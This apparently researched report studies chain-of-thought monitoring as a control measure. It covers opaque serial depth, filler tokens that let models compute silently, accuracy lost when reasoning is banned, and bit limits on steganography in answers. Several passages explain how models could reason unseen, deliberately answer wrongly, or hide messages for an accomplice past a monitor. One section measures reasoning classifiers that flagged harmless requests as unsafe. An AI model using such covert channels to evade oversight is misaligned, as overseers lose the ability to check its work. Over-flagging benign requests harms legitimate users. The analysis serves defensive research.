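Layers are an awkward unit for comparing models because designers can draw layer boundaries differently. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead proposes measuring opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without an intermediate step that a person can read.

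They calculate it by breaking the model into simple operations on at most two numbers and assuming that independent operations happen simultaneously. Adding four numbers then takes two rounds, and adding 4,096 takes 12. In an ordinary transformer, every token counts as readable, so the longest unreadable path is the one that produces a single token.

The calculated upper bounds on depth for Google's Gemma 3 models are 4,490 operations for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. The formula for the largest is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the text adds only 20 operations. Most of these operations are single additions or multiplications, and one step of an argument may need a great many of them, so a depth of 11,662 allows less reasoning than the number may suggest.

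Other designs allow far more. In this table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the length of the list of numbers for each token and *C* the number of unreadable thinking steps:

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network, which passes internal numbers from each token to the next | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
| Latent chain of thought, which feeds internal numbers back in place of words | *L* × *C* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
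| Unreadable memory that lasts between queries | No bound from *L*, *T* and *D* |

If a model as deep as the largest Gemma 3 took 1,000 latent thinking steps, its bound would rise from 11,662 to nearly 12 million. Forbidding visible reasoning would not prevent those steps.

Opaque serial depth depends on a judgement about what counts as readable. If a model wrote its reasoning in a private code, a calculation that treated every token as readable would not detect that the reasoning was hidden. The measure therefore gives an upper limit on the computation a model can do without writing it out, but it doesn't rule out encoded reasoning in the text.

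*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a more precise rule. Text counts as readable if the model first learned its tokens from material that people can understand and nobody has changed the design to give those tokens another use. The rule deliberately ignores later training, even training that makes the text illegible, which lets a developer calculate a model's opaque serial depth before training it.

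Redwood Research found no open-source reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has grown so slowly that running a model's layers twice, as a "looped" transformer can, would add as much depth as years of growth. Redwood notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors. The cause is unclear, but Redwood considers the public evidence consistent with a deeper design.

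### Filler tokens and the early negative results

A filler token, such as a dot or the next number in a count, carries no information about the problem. It can still help, because each one gives the model another position at which to compute. The model processes these positions in parallel, through the same layers as every other position, so filler adds computation but doesn't allow a longer chain of sequential steps.

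Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that idealised transformers with enough filler can solve every problem in TC⁰ but none outside it. Repeating the layers extends the range of problems they can solve. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) reports that such results are robust to changes in attention type and model width.

In early experiments, the commercial models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested whether a transformer could learn to use filler at all. They trained a very small model on 3SUM, a puzzle in which the model must decide whether any three entries in a list add up to a multiple of ten. In the simple list 3, 8, 5, 9, the answer is yes, because 3 + 8 + 9 = 20. With a row of dots as filler, the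 model can use each dot's position to add one pair and look for a third entry that brings the total to a multiple of ten, and it can check all the pairs at once.

The model reached 100% accuracy with dots, but without them its accuracy stayed low on the harder versions of the puzzle, even after five times as much training. However, it learned to use the dots only from worked solutions that split the puzzle into independent pieces, not from those in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the commercial models of the time were unlikely to benefit from the dots, though nothing in the architecture ruled it out.

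### Counting to 300 before answering

Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler tokens without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested about 20 models on 907 mostly easy competition problems. Greenblatt assembled this new set because Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% to 90% on older ones, including MATH, without any reasoning. Its success on the older sets was also unrelated to problem difficulty, which suggests it had memorised answers.

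Each prompt gave ten solved examples and told the model to reply with only a number. The prompt then gave the problem, followed by nothing, a count from 1 to 300, or four more copies of the problem. For Anthropic's models, software also began the reply with "Answer:". For the other models, "Answer:" appeared only at the end of the prompt, which is a weaker control.

| Model | Problem once | With a count to 300 | Problem five times |
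|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 18.4% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |

The kind of filler made little difference. Opus 4.5 scored 50% with rows of dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum placeholder text. Repeating the problem was generally more reliable than adding filler, especially for weaker models. One commenter suggested that repetition helps because a transformer processes each word using only the text up to that point, so it has the whole problem available from the start of the second copy.

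On generated arithmetic expressions, Opus 4.5's score rose from 46.8% to 58.7% with a count to 100 as filler, and to 59.8% with ten copies of the problem. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with the count, but rose to 68.3% with ten copies.

Even the clear gains are small compared with those from written reasoning. When Opus 4.5 could use 12,000 reasoning tokens, it solved 90.6% of the competition problems. Filler closed about an eighth of the gap between 45.2% and that score.

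Another commenter asked whether the phrase "extra space to process the problem" in the prompt had nudged the model to try harder. Greenblatt tested this on Opus 4.5 and found that the gain came from the filler tokens themselves. Removing the explanation left the score at 50.4%, and calling the numbers "distractor tokens" left it at 51.1%. When the prompt mentioned filler but none was included, the score was 45.8%, almost the same as the baseline without filler.

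Greenblatt had also described the effect as a basic form of "meta-cognition", because the model must somehow determine what to compute at each position. Commenters replied that the model might only be doing more operations in parallel, or something like trying several strategies at once. Greenblatt agreed that the term needed more caveats.

One commenter called the gain unsurprising because theorists had already shown that intermediate tokens let transformers solve harder problems. But someone pointed out in reply that those proofs concern tokens the model picks. They don't explain the gain from a fixed count to 300, which contains no result for the model to read back. Greenblatt raised a separate concern that filler may help only with arithmetic, which the experiments could not settle.

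### Reading the computation from a model's activations

Filler does help with at least some other tasks. In *Reading Between the Dots*, an ICML paper, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked questions such as which letter ends the name of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state. The model has to recall Chandigarh and then find the "h". Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70% on questions like this and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations.

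Brauer and colleagues then examined what the model was computing with the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the tokens they most resemble. One question asked for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, which is 74 + 6. The first number typically appeared at early filler positions and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

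To test whether the model used this information, they copied the activations at the filler positions from one question into another. In a task that required recalling one fact and adding a given number, this raised the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th among the second question's possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. This is good evidence that part of the computation happens at the filler positions.

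They could also recover the hidden values without knowing them in advance. A program collected the 50 tokens that stood out most across the filler positions, and a second language model guessed from this list what the first had been computing. The best guessing model had the right values among its top two guesses in 82% to 94% of cases. It relied on the words in the list as well as the numbers. For the sums of two facts, removing the words cut its success on DeepSeek V3 from 82.3% to 36.4%.

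On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers with or without filler, but filler spread them over more positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This fits the theory that filler gives the model more positions to compute in but no more serial steps, although the comparison covers only one task.

An auditor could use this method to monitor silent computation, but it requires the model's activations, which customers of closed models cannot see. Brauer and colleagues also chose tasks whose intermediate results can be expressed as a word or number, and no model was trying to conceal anything. They think an intention to deceive is harder to recover than an atomic number.

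Models can also write the filler themselves. When given examples and told not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5 did so in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, counting to 25 raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%. A monitor that checks for visible reasoning would find none in such a reply. To prevent this, a deployer has to reject everything except the answer, including text that looks meaningless.

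### As silent ability grows

Newer models also solve more problems without filler. On Greenblatt's competition problems, with each problem stated once, Claude Opus 3 scored 19.2%, Opus 4 scored 37.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 45.2%.

Models have also become better at chaining facts without written steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked questions such as "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died?" The model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of such two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones correctly. Brauer and colleagues report that the three-step score was only 18% without filler.

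This ability may depend on how a model learned the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B on invented facts. Without writing out steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extends the measurements to 43 benchmarks and to newer models such as GPT-5.5. It expresses a model's ability without chain-of-thought as a time horizon, the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. Greenblatt earlier estimated that repeating the problem makes a capable model's horizon about 1.3 times as long.

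Suppressing a model's written reasoning therefore limits what it can work out but does not stop it from reasoning. Its accuracy without written steps also indicates how much it can do unseen. Opus 4.5 could solve only half as many of Greenblatt's problems without written reasoning, so the ban greatly reduced its accuracy but also limited what it could work out unseen. If a later model scored 90% with written reasoning and 85% without it, the ban would lower accuracy by only five points but would no longer be much evidence that the model had done nothing complicated before answering.

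As models get better at reasoning without written steps, removing the chain of thought becomes a weaker defence against encoded reasoning. A model that can do the reasoning in its activations can still do it when the written steps are removed. It could, for instance, find the right answer and deliberately give a wrong one, without writing anything that a monitor could catch. The defence against covert messages isn't weakened in the same way, because they still have to fit into the answer however much the model computes.

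Opaque serial depth limits how much serial computation an ordinary transformer can do without written steps, however well it is trained. But the limit is loose, as the shortcut for the cups shows, and a provider can raise it by changing the model's design. A deployer can learn more by testing the model on the actual task and requiring an immediate answer. Some test prompts should repeat the problem or add filler, because a plain prompt can understate what the model can do without written steps.

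## The accuracy lost on GPQA, MATH and other tests

In May 2026, researchers measured how much the simplest form of the defence reduces accuracy. They told three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) to reply with only a boxed final answer. They also cut off every reply after 64 tokens on GPQA Diamond and 512 on MATH-500. Accuracy fell by 20 to 33 percentage points on GPQA and by 28 to 43 points on MATH-500, depending on the model.

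For comparison, the researchers used ordinary replies in which the same models had shown their reasoning. They removed the line that stated the answer, gave the rest back to the model along with the question, and asked for the answer alone. The model wrote only an answer in both conditions, but in one it could read its own earlier reasoning.

In their ordinary replies, two of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored about 81% and 80% on GPQA and about 95% and 92% on MATH-500. Losses in the reported range would lower these scores to roughly 47% to 61% on GPQA and 49% to 67% on MATH-500.

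Accuracy losses of 20 percentage points or more are too large to be due to chance. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a model that scores 50% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. On MATH-500, the margin is about four points. A five-point difference between two models' losses could therefore easily be due to chance.

### What the length limits did to the figures

The models may have reasoned within the token limit, which would make the measured loss too small. This is more likely on MATH-500, because 512 tokens is enough for a short worked solution, and in *Thinking Inertia* DeepSeek-V4-Flash often wrote more than an answer to MATH problems even under a strict instruction. The 64-token limit on GPQA allows a couple of sentences at most, so the GPQA scores are probably closer to what the models can do with no written reasoning.

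The limits also introduced an error in the other direction. A small fraction of DeepSeek's and MiMo's replies on MATH-500 hit the limit while the models were still reasoning. The researchers marked these wrong, but some would have been right if the models had answered immediately. Suppose a model hit the limit on 25 of the 500 problems and would have got ten of them right with an immediate answer. Its loss would then be two points smaller than reported, which is small compared with a fall of 28 points or more.

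The choice of comparison probably matters more. The researchers turned off separate reasoning modes wherever the provider allowed it, so the losses start from what a model achieves in an ordinary reply. Many deployers would be giving up a full reasoning mode. The developer's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), helps to estimate the difference, because it covers one of the same models:

| How DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered | GPQA Diamond |
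|---|---|
| Reasoning mode at maximum effort | 88.1% |
| Reasoning mode off, with working in the reply | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek's own "Non-think" setting | 71.2% |
| Final answer only, 64-token limit | roughly 48% to 61% |

The loss would be about 27 to 40 points, instead of 20 to 33, if measured from the top row. This estimate is rough because the scores come from two groups that used different prompts and settings. The starting point hardly matters on MATH-500, because the model already scored 95% in ordinary replies and a reasoning mode could add at most a few points.

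The two middle rows both have the reasoning mode off, yet they differ by almost ten points, so "reasoning off" evidently covers more than one condition, even for one model on one test.

### Reading a loss in percentage points

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 50% on a four-option test raises the share of wrong answers from 20% to 50%. Someone who has to find and correct the mistakes then has two and a half times as much work.

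Random guessing earns 25% on such a test, so the model's margin above guessing shrinks from 55 points to 25, a loss of more than half.

A simple correction makes scores on different kinds of test easier to compare. Suppose a model can solve a share *k* of the questions and picks evenly among the four options on the rest. Its accuracy *p* is then:

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4

Rearranging this gives the share it can solve:

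*k* = (*p* − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

When the model scores 80%, it can solve about 73% of the questions, and when it scores 50%, it can solve about 33%. The share it can solve falls by 40 points while the score falls by only 30, because the model guesses some of the questions it can't solve correctly.

With the same correction, dividing by 0.75, the May 2026 GPQA losses of 20 to 33 points become about 27 to 44. This is almost the same as the 28 to 43 points lost on MATH-500, where guessing gains almost nothing. The correction is crude, since a model can often rule out one or two options without solving the question, but it removes most of the apparent gap between the two tests in how much a ban on reasoning lowers accuracy.

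The significance of a drop in points also depends on the starting score. A 30-point fall from 95% to 65% multiplies errors by seven. A fall from 60% to 30% less than doubles them, but it leaves the model barely better than chance on a four-option test. On a very hard test, the drop can be small because the starting score was already low. Going from 12% to 3% is a loss of only nine points, but it means the model loses three quarters of its correct answers.

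### "No thinking" scores from models that still reason

Published comparisons of reasoning "on" and "off" often show accuracy losses much smaller than 20 to 43 points. Many of them skip the reasoning block but don't restrict the reply, so the model can still write out its reasoning there.

Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, compared the two modes in three open models that had learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model. To skip the reasoning, they gave the model an empty reasoning block, or one with only a stock line to the effect that the thinking was finished. The models then wrote their replies freely:

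| Model | Test | Accuracy with thinking | Accuracy without | Tokens with thinking | Tokens without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 83.8% | 68.6% | 5,445 | 1,411 |
| 7B | MATH-500 | 93.0% | 78.0% | 4,100 | 781 |
| 32B | MATH-500 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 3,462 | 3,550 |
| 1.5B | GPQA Diamond | 24.8% | 18.2% | 9,818 | 945 |
| 7B | GPQA Diamond | 47.5% | 19.2% | 8,447 | 688 |
| 32B | GPQA Diamond | 62.1% | 62.6% | 6,690 | 6,576 |

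The smallest model's score on MATH-500 fell 15 points to 68.6%, although it still wrote about 1,400 tokens per problem. That is nearly three times the limit in the May 2026 test and plenty for a full solution, so the model was still reasoning, but briefly.

The 32B model lost no accuracy on either test, but its replies were as long as before. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, they were 25% longer with thinking "off". The model was still reasoning in its replies, so its accuracy does not show that a large model can do without reasoning.

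Some of the GPQA losses are also hard to interpret. The 7B model's score without thinking is below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its replies may have contained no readable answer. In that case, the 28-point loss reflects both reasoning and formatting failures. The 1.5B model was already scoring at the level of guessing with thinking on, so its loss doesn't show how much reasoning helps.

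The same control did less damage on easy problems. The 7B model lost only 4.7 points on GSM8K, although its replies averaged just 268 tokens. It lost 13.3 points on AIME 2025, but the scores on that test all move in steps of 6.7 points, which suggests that the sample had 15 problems and the model solved two fewer.

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma et al., 2025) uses "without thinking" in the same loose sense. Ma and colleagues also closed the reasoning block with a stock sentence, after which the model wrote out its solution in the reply. With both versions held to about 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3% on a set of competition problems without a thinking block and 28.9% with one. This is useful to know when tokens are limited, because a model that starts on the solution immediately is more likely to finish it. But the better-scoring version still wrote out a solution,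 so the result can't be used to estimate how the model would do if it could write only the answer.

A larger comparison points the same way. Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRBench*, ran six models with adjustable reasoning on five tests of mathematics, science and programming. The table gives the change in average accuracy when they set the models not to think:

| Model | Change in accuracy, in points | Tokens with full thinking | Tokens without |
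|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B | −24.5 | 13,500 | 915 |
| gpt-oss-20B | −11.9 | 19,700 | 800 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −3.7 | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | −1.6 | 8,900 | 2,400 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.5 | 16,400 | 5,500 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +6.9 | 26,600 | 14,000 |

The two models that wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens per question lost by far the most accuracy. The four that lost little or gained still wrote between 1,700 and 14,000. A comparison of six models that differ in many other ways can't prove that the remaining text explains the difference in losses, but the pattern is what one would expect if the reasoning had moved into the reply.

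The averages also combine very different results on individual tests. Qwen3.5-9B lost 16.7 points on AIME 2025 and 1.5 on GPQA, and gained 1.8 on MATH-500. Its overall gain comes mostly from the two programming tests, where it improved by 14.3 and 9.3 points. With thinking on, it wrote more than 16,000 tokens per programming problem, so some attempts may have run out of tokens or strayed from the problem before producing a program.

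The differences in the table are more reliable than the averages used to calculate them. For Qwen3.5-9B, the five scores with thinking average 50.9%, but the printed average is 40.9%. The printed average without thinking is also ten points too low, so the difference between the two is correct.

None of these scores can replace an answer-only score. The difference between a full reasoning score and a "no thinking" score measures how much accuracy a longer chain of thought adds over a shorter one. It doesn't measure the accuracy lost to the defence, which is meant to remove both.

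### Current models and harder tests

Vals AI has dropped GPQA, and in September Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its Intelligence Index, a composite score built from several tests. Scores on harder tests have more room to rise. One such test is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of academic questions with short, checkable answers that can't be found with a quick web search. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard is 55.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

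DeepSeek tested both of its V4 models on Humanity's Last Exam and many other tests, at several levels of reasoning. These are the scores at the lowest and highest settings:

| Test | V4-Flash: Non-think | V4-Flash: Max | V4-Pro: Non-think | V4-Pro: Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic multiple choice) | 83.0 | 86.2 | 82.9 | 87.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.2 | 88.1 | 72.9 | 90.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.1 | 34.8 | 7.7 | 37.7 |
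| HMMT, February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 94.8 | 31.7 | 95.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 55.2 | 91.6 | 56.8 | 93.5 |
| MRCR (finding items in very long texts) | 37.5 | 78.7 | 44.7 | 83.5 |
| SWE Verified (repairing real software) | 73.7 | 79.0 | 73.6 | 80.6 |

V4-Flash lost 17 points on GPQA, one of the smaller drops, and 36 on LiveCodeBench. It lost the most in competition mathematics, with a drop of 54 points on HMMT, as one would expect of problems with many dependent steps. The 41-point drop on MRCR is more surprising, because that test is mainly about retrieving things from a long text. On Humanity's Last Exam the model lost only 27 points, but these were more than three quarters of its correct answers.

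Answer-only output would reduce accuracy by even more than these large losses. DeepSeek's usual prompt for mathematics included an instruction to reason step by step, apparently in Non-think mode as well, so the HMMT figures compare a model that reasons in its reply with one that reasons at great length in a separate block.

For the knowledge and reasoning tests, DeepSeek also set different context limits, with 8,000 tokens in Non-think mode and 384,000 at Max. Some long solutions may have hit the smaller limit, so part of the loss may come from unfinished replies. Unfinished replies, or a difference in how much the two models wrote, might also explain why V4-Pro did worse than the smaller V4-Flash on HMMT in Non-think mode, when the two were level at Max.

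For the leading commercial models, the comparisons with reasoning on and off are less detailed. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at each of its settings on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index:

| Reasoning setting | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|
| Max | 47 |
| Extra high | 44 |
| High | 42 |
| Medium | 39 |
| Low | 33 |
| Off | 28 |

The model lost 19 points between the highest reasoning setting and the lowest. More than half of that loss came below the medium setting, so a modest amount of reasoning provided much of the benefit. The score with reasoning off is less certain than the others because some of its component results are missing and it may be an estimate.

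The index combines ten evaluations, some of which are ratings from head-to-head comparisons converted to a common scale. A fall from 47 to 28 therefore doesn't mean that the model failed 19 more questions in every hundred.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 45 on version 4.3 of the index with reasoning off, two points below GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting. With reasoning on, Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by four points on version 4.2, according to Artificial Analysis. If that lead carried over to the later versions, Astra would score about 51 with reasoning and lose about six points without it, while GPT-5.6 Sol loses 19 points.

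Astra became much better with its reasoning off, but the score can't show how, so it doesn't establish that the newest models hardly need written reasoning. With reasoning off, Astra still wrote about 12 million tokens on the index. Some of that text was the requested work, since many of the tests ask for long documents or work in several stages, but there was ample room for reasoning as well. The model may also be doing more in its activations, as Redwood Research's suspicion of a deeper design would imply. To find out what Astra can do with a bare answer, a deployer would have to test it with nothing else allowed.

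Greenblatt ran that stricter kind of test on Claude Opus 4.5, an older commercial model. The model lost about 45 points, slightly above the range for MATH-500 in the May 2026 test, and it was less likely to have memorised Greenblatt's problems.

### Tasks where the loss is small

Researchers knew before the current reasoning models that written steps help more on some tasks than on others. Sprague and colleagues' *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain of thought helped mainly on mathematics and symbolic logic. On MMLU, direct answers were almost as accurate as reasoned ones unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign.

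Those models are now old, and most had no special training in long reasoning, but the division still partly holds. V4-Flash and V4-Pro lost only 3.2 and 4.6 points on MMLU-Pro when DeepSeek switched them from Max to Non-think. Subject still matters more than format. *Thinking Inertia* found that Qwen3-32B lost much more accuracy on the calculation questions in MMLU and MMLU-Pro than on the other questions.

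*DeepSeek-V4* reports that without reasoning, accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short facts, fell from 34.1% to 23.1% for V4-Flash and from 57.9% to 45.0% for V4-Pro. These drops seem to weaken the rule that facts need no reasoning. A model may recall a well-known fact in a single step, but it might need to write down related facts or compare candidates to recall an obscure one. If so, a test of common facts will underestimate the loss on rare ones.

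Software repair is a different kind of exception. V4-Flash lost 5.3 points on SWE Verified and V4-Pro lost 7.0, much less than on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. In the repair tests, the model worked as an agent that could run commands and edit files for up to 500 rounds, reading the results each time. A failed test or an error message gives the model information that it would otherwise have had to work out, and it can build on the record of its earlier commands.

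The small loss on SWE Verified therefore shows that an agent can often manage without a separate reasoning block, but not that it could manage without writing intermediate text. DeepSeek's figures don't cover an answer-only version of the task, in which the agent would have to produce the whole repair in one go, without running any commands first.

### Classification with few false alarms

Removing the reasoning can improve performance on one kind of task, safety filtering, in which a system labels each message safe or unsafe. The operator usually cares a great deal about false alarms, because each one blocks a legitimate user.

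Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning’s Razor*, studied filters of this sort, along with detectors that check whether an answer is supported by the documents it was meant to use. In the condition without reasoning, their software wrote the beginning of the answer and then read the probability that the model gave to each label. In the other condition, the model wrote its reasoning first, and the software then read the probabilities in the same way. Because the model could not write anything in the first condition, the study is a much stricter test of direct answers than most comparisons of thinking modes.

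They measured ordinary accuracy, and also the share of bad cases that a classifier caught when it could raise false alarms on no more than 1% of good ones. These are the results for the models with special training in the task:

| Classifier | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Caught at 1% false alarms, with reasoning | Caught at 1% false alarms, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unsafe text | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
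| Lynx-8B, unsupported answers | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Lynx-70B, unsupported answers | 86.5% | 76.4% | 52.7% | 55.9% |

Reasoning improved ordinary accuracy in all three cases but made the classifier worse under the strict limit. General-purpose models with no special training tended to show the same pattern.

The two measures can disagree because they use different cut-offs. For ordinary accuracy, the safety filter flags a message when it gives more than a 50% probability that the message is unsafe. At that cut-off, the filter with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe messages but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones, which would mean 15,300 false alarms for every 100,000 safe messages.

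To reduce the false alarms to 1,000, the operator has to raise the cut-off score for flagging a message. This works if the mistaken flags have lower scores than the correct ones, as they often did without reasoning. With reasoning, the classifier gave most messages a score close to 0% or 100%, including many it got wrong, so a cut-off high enough to exclude the confident mistakes also excluded most of the correct detections.

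Chegini and colleagues observed this by stopping the reasoning after each token and reading the classifier's probability that the request was unsafe. In one case, a user had made a harmless request for the script of a one-minute video about making money with AI tools. The probability started at 9% and climbed to 99% as the classifier wrote about possible scams and vulnerable people. Average scores for other false alarms rose in a similar way, so the reasoning seems to have led the model to these mistakes.

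The advantage of direct answers depends on being able to read the model's probabilities. When the models instead stated their confidence in words or numbers, reasoning helped a little. But stated confidence worked much worse under strict false-alarm limits, and on several datasets it caught nothing at a 1% false-alarm rate. A deployer whose provider returns only text might therefore not get the benefit of direct answers.

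Combining the scores from both conditions preserved most of the accuracy achieved with reasoning and the better detection achieved without it. But this requires the model to write out its reasoning, so a deployer who wants to forbid reasoning cannot use it. Under a strict limit on false positives, the direct classifier is the better choice for that deployer, although the safety filter still missed 60% of unsafe messages.

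## What a bare answer can still carry

A deployer who accepts these losses gets a much shorter output. The deployer can then use simple arithmetic to calculate an upper limit on the hidden information in that output, whatever code the sender and receiver have agreed on.

The unit is the bit, the amount of information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities, such as the result of a coin toss. Two bits distinguish four possibilities and three bits distinguish eight. A receiver who sees only the output can't tell apart more cases than there are different outputs, so:

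most bits an output can carry = log₂(number of different outputs allowed)

A one-letter answer from A to D can carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A million such answers can carry at most two million bits, or 250 kilobytes, enough for about 40,000 words of plain text.

Free text can carry far more information. If a model can choose any token from a vocabulary of 100,000, each token can carry up to log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. Outputs limited to 64 and 512 tokens in the May 2026 accuracy test could therefore carry at most about 1,060 and 8,500 bits. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens can carry up to about 166,000 bits, more than 80,000 times as much as a single letter.

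The count has to include everything the receiver can observe. If the model can also refuse to answer, there are five possible outputs and the ceiling rises to 2.3 bits. If the deployer's program accepts each letter in four styles, there are 16 outputs and the ceiling is 4 bits, so a strict format check is worth having even when the styles mean the same thing. The ceiling for a bare answer applies only if the model writes nothing else, which an instruction alone doesn't guarantee.

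### Text that has to look normal

Nearly all possible 10,000-token sequences are gibberish. A message that has to go unnoticed must fit into text that the model might plausibly have written, and such text is quite predictable.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this predictability with a "branching factor", the effective number of tokens a model chooses between at each step. A model that always picked evenly between two tokens would have a branching factor of 2, and one with no choice would have a factor of 1. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, four fine-tuned models based on Llama had branching factors between 1.23 and 1.31. Taking the base-2 logarithm gives about 0.30 to 0.39 bits per token, instead of 16.6.

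At that rate, a 10,000-token chain of thought has room for about 3,000 to 3,900 bits, roughly 2% of its ceiling, and a 64-token reply has room for about 19 to 25 bits. These are rough estimates rather than limits, because the sampling settings excluded the least likely tokens, which lowers the branching factor, and a sender who accepted slightly odd wording could fit in more.

The choices are also unevenly spread. According to *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), models write most tokens in a chain of thought with little uncertainty, and many of these are word endings or parts of mathematical expressions. Only a minority are real choices, often at points where the reasoning could go in different directions.

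### Answers that have to be right

If a question has one right answer and the model must always give it, the answer can carry no hidden information, because log₂ 1 = 0. To send any, the model has to get some answers wrong.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 100 four-option questions and can miss exactly five without arousing suspicion. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose the five questions and 3⁵ = 243 ways to choose the wrong options, which gives:

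log₂(75,287,520 × 243) ≈ 34 bits

One hundred unrestricted answers can carry at most 200 bits, and requiring 95% accuracy cuts that by about five sixths. Over a million questions, the same error rate would lower the limit from 250 kilobytes to about 46. The calculation assumes that the receiver knows the right answers and can therefore spot the wrong ones.

But when the model can't solve a question, a pure guess is equally likely to be right whichever option it picks, so it can use its choice to carry hidden information without lowering its expected accuracy. Under the simple guessing formula from the accuracy comparison, a model that scores 80% is guessing on about 27 questions in every 100, and one that scores 50% is guessing on about 67. At two bits per guess, a fall from 80% to 50% raises the amount it can hide this way from about 53 bits to about 133 per 100 questions. Forbidding reasoning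 can therefore slightly increase how much bare answers can hide, but it also removes the reasoning text, which could hide much more.

Open tasks have many acceptable answers. An essay can make its points in several orders, and two programs can do the same job with different names for everything in them. In Yang and colleagues' results for story writing, one family of models had a branching factor of 4.05 before fine-tuning and between 2.17 and 2.35 after two common kinds of fine-tuning. The fine-tuned figures correspond to about 1.1 to 1.2 bits per token, so a 2,000-token story would have room for 2,200 to 2,500 bits, or some 300 characters of plain text.

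Suppose the model had reasoned for 10,000 tokens before writing that story, and that this reasoning was as predictable as its reasoning on exam questions. Removing the reasoning would cut the number of tokens by 83% but the room for hidden information by only about 55% to 64%, so the share of text removed can overstate how much the defence achieves.

Schulz and colleagues found that, with reasoning disabled, models learned to hide messages they were given in ordinary replies far more easily than they learned to reason covertly in those replies.

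### What an informed receiver gains

A bit count gives the maximum information an answer could carry, which may be more than it does carry. Auditors traditionally look for steganography (hiding a message inside something ordinary) by comparing suspect text with text they know contains no hidden message. This method is circular for a model's reasoning, because auditors would already need to know which examples hide something to collect ones that don't.

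Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, instead define hidden information by its effect on decisions. They compare a receiver who knows the code with a "sentinel", a trusted observer of similar ability who doesn't. Both attempt the same task with and without the message:

gain = best score with the message − best score without it

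steganographic gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain

A positive gap means that the message contains something useful that the receiver can exploit better than the sentinel can.

The definition works even for a single letter. Suppose a model answers a chemistry question with "B", and an accomplice can tell from the letter whether a shipment has left a warehouse. Beforehand, yes and no are equally likely. Their accuracy on the question about the shipment is:

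| | Without the letter | With the letter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplice | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| Sentinel | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The gap is 50 points, the largest possible for a yes/no question with equally likely answers, even though the letter carries only one bit. Anwar and colleagues use a one-bit case with the same numbers in one of their proofs.

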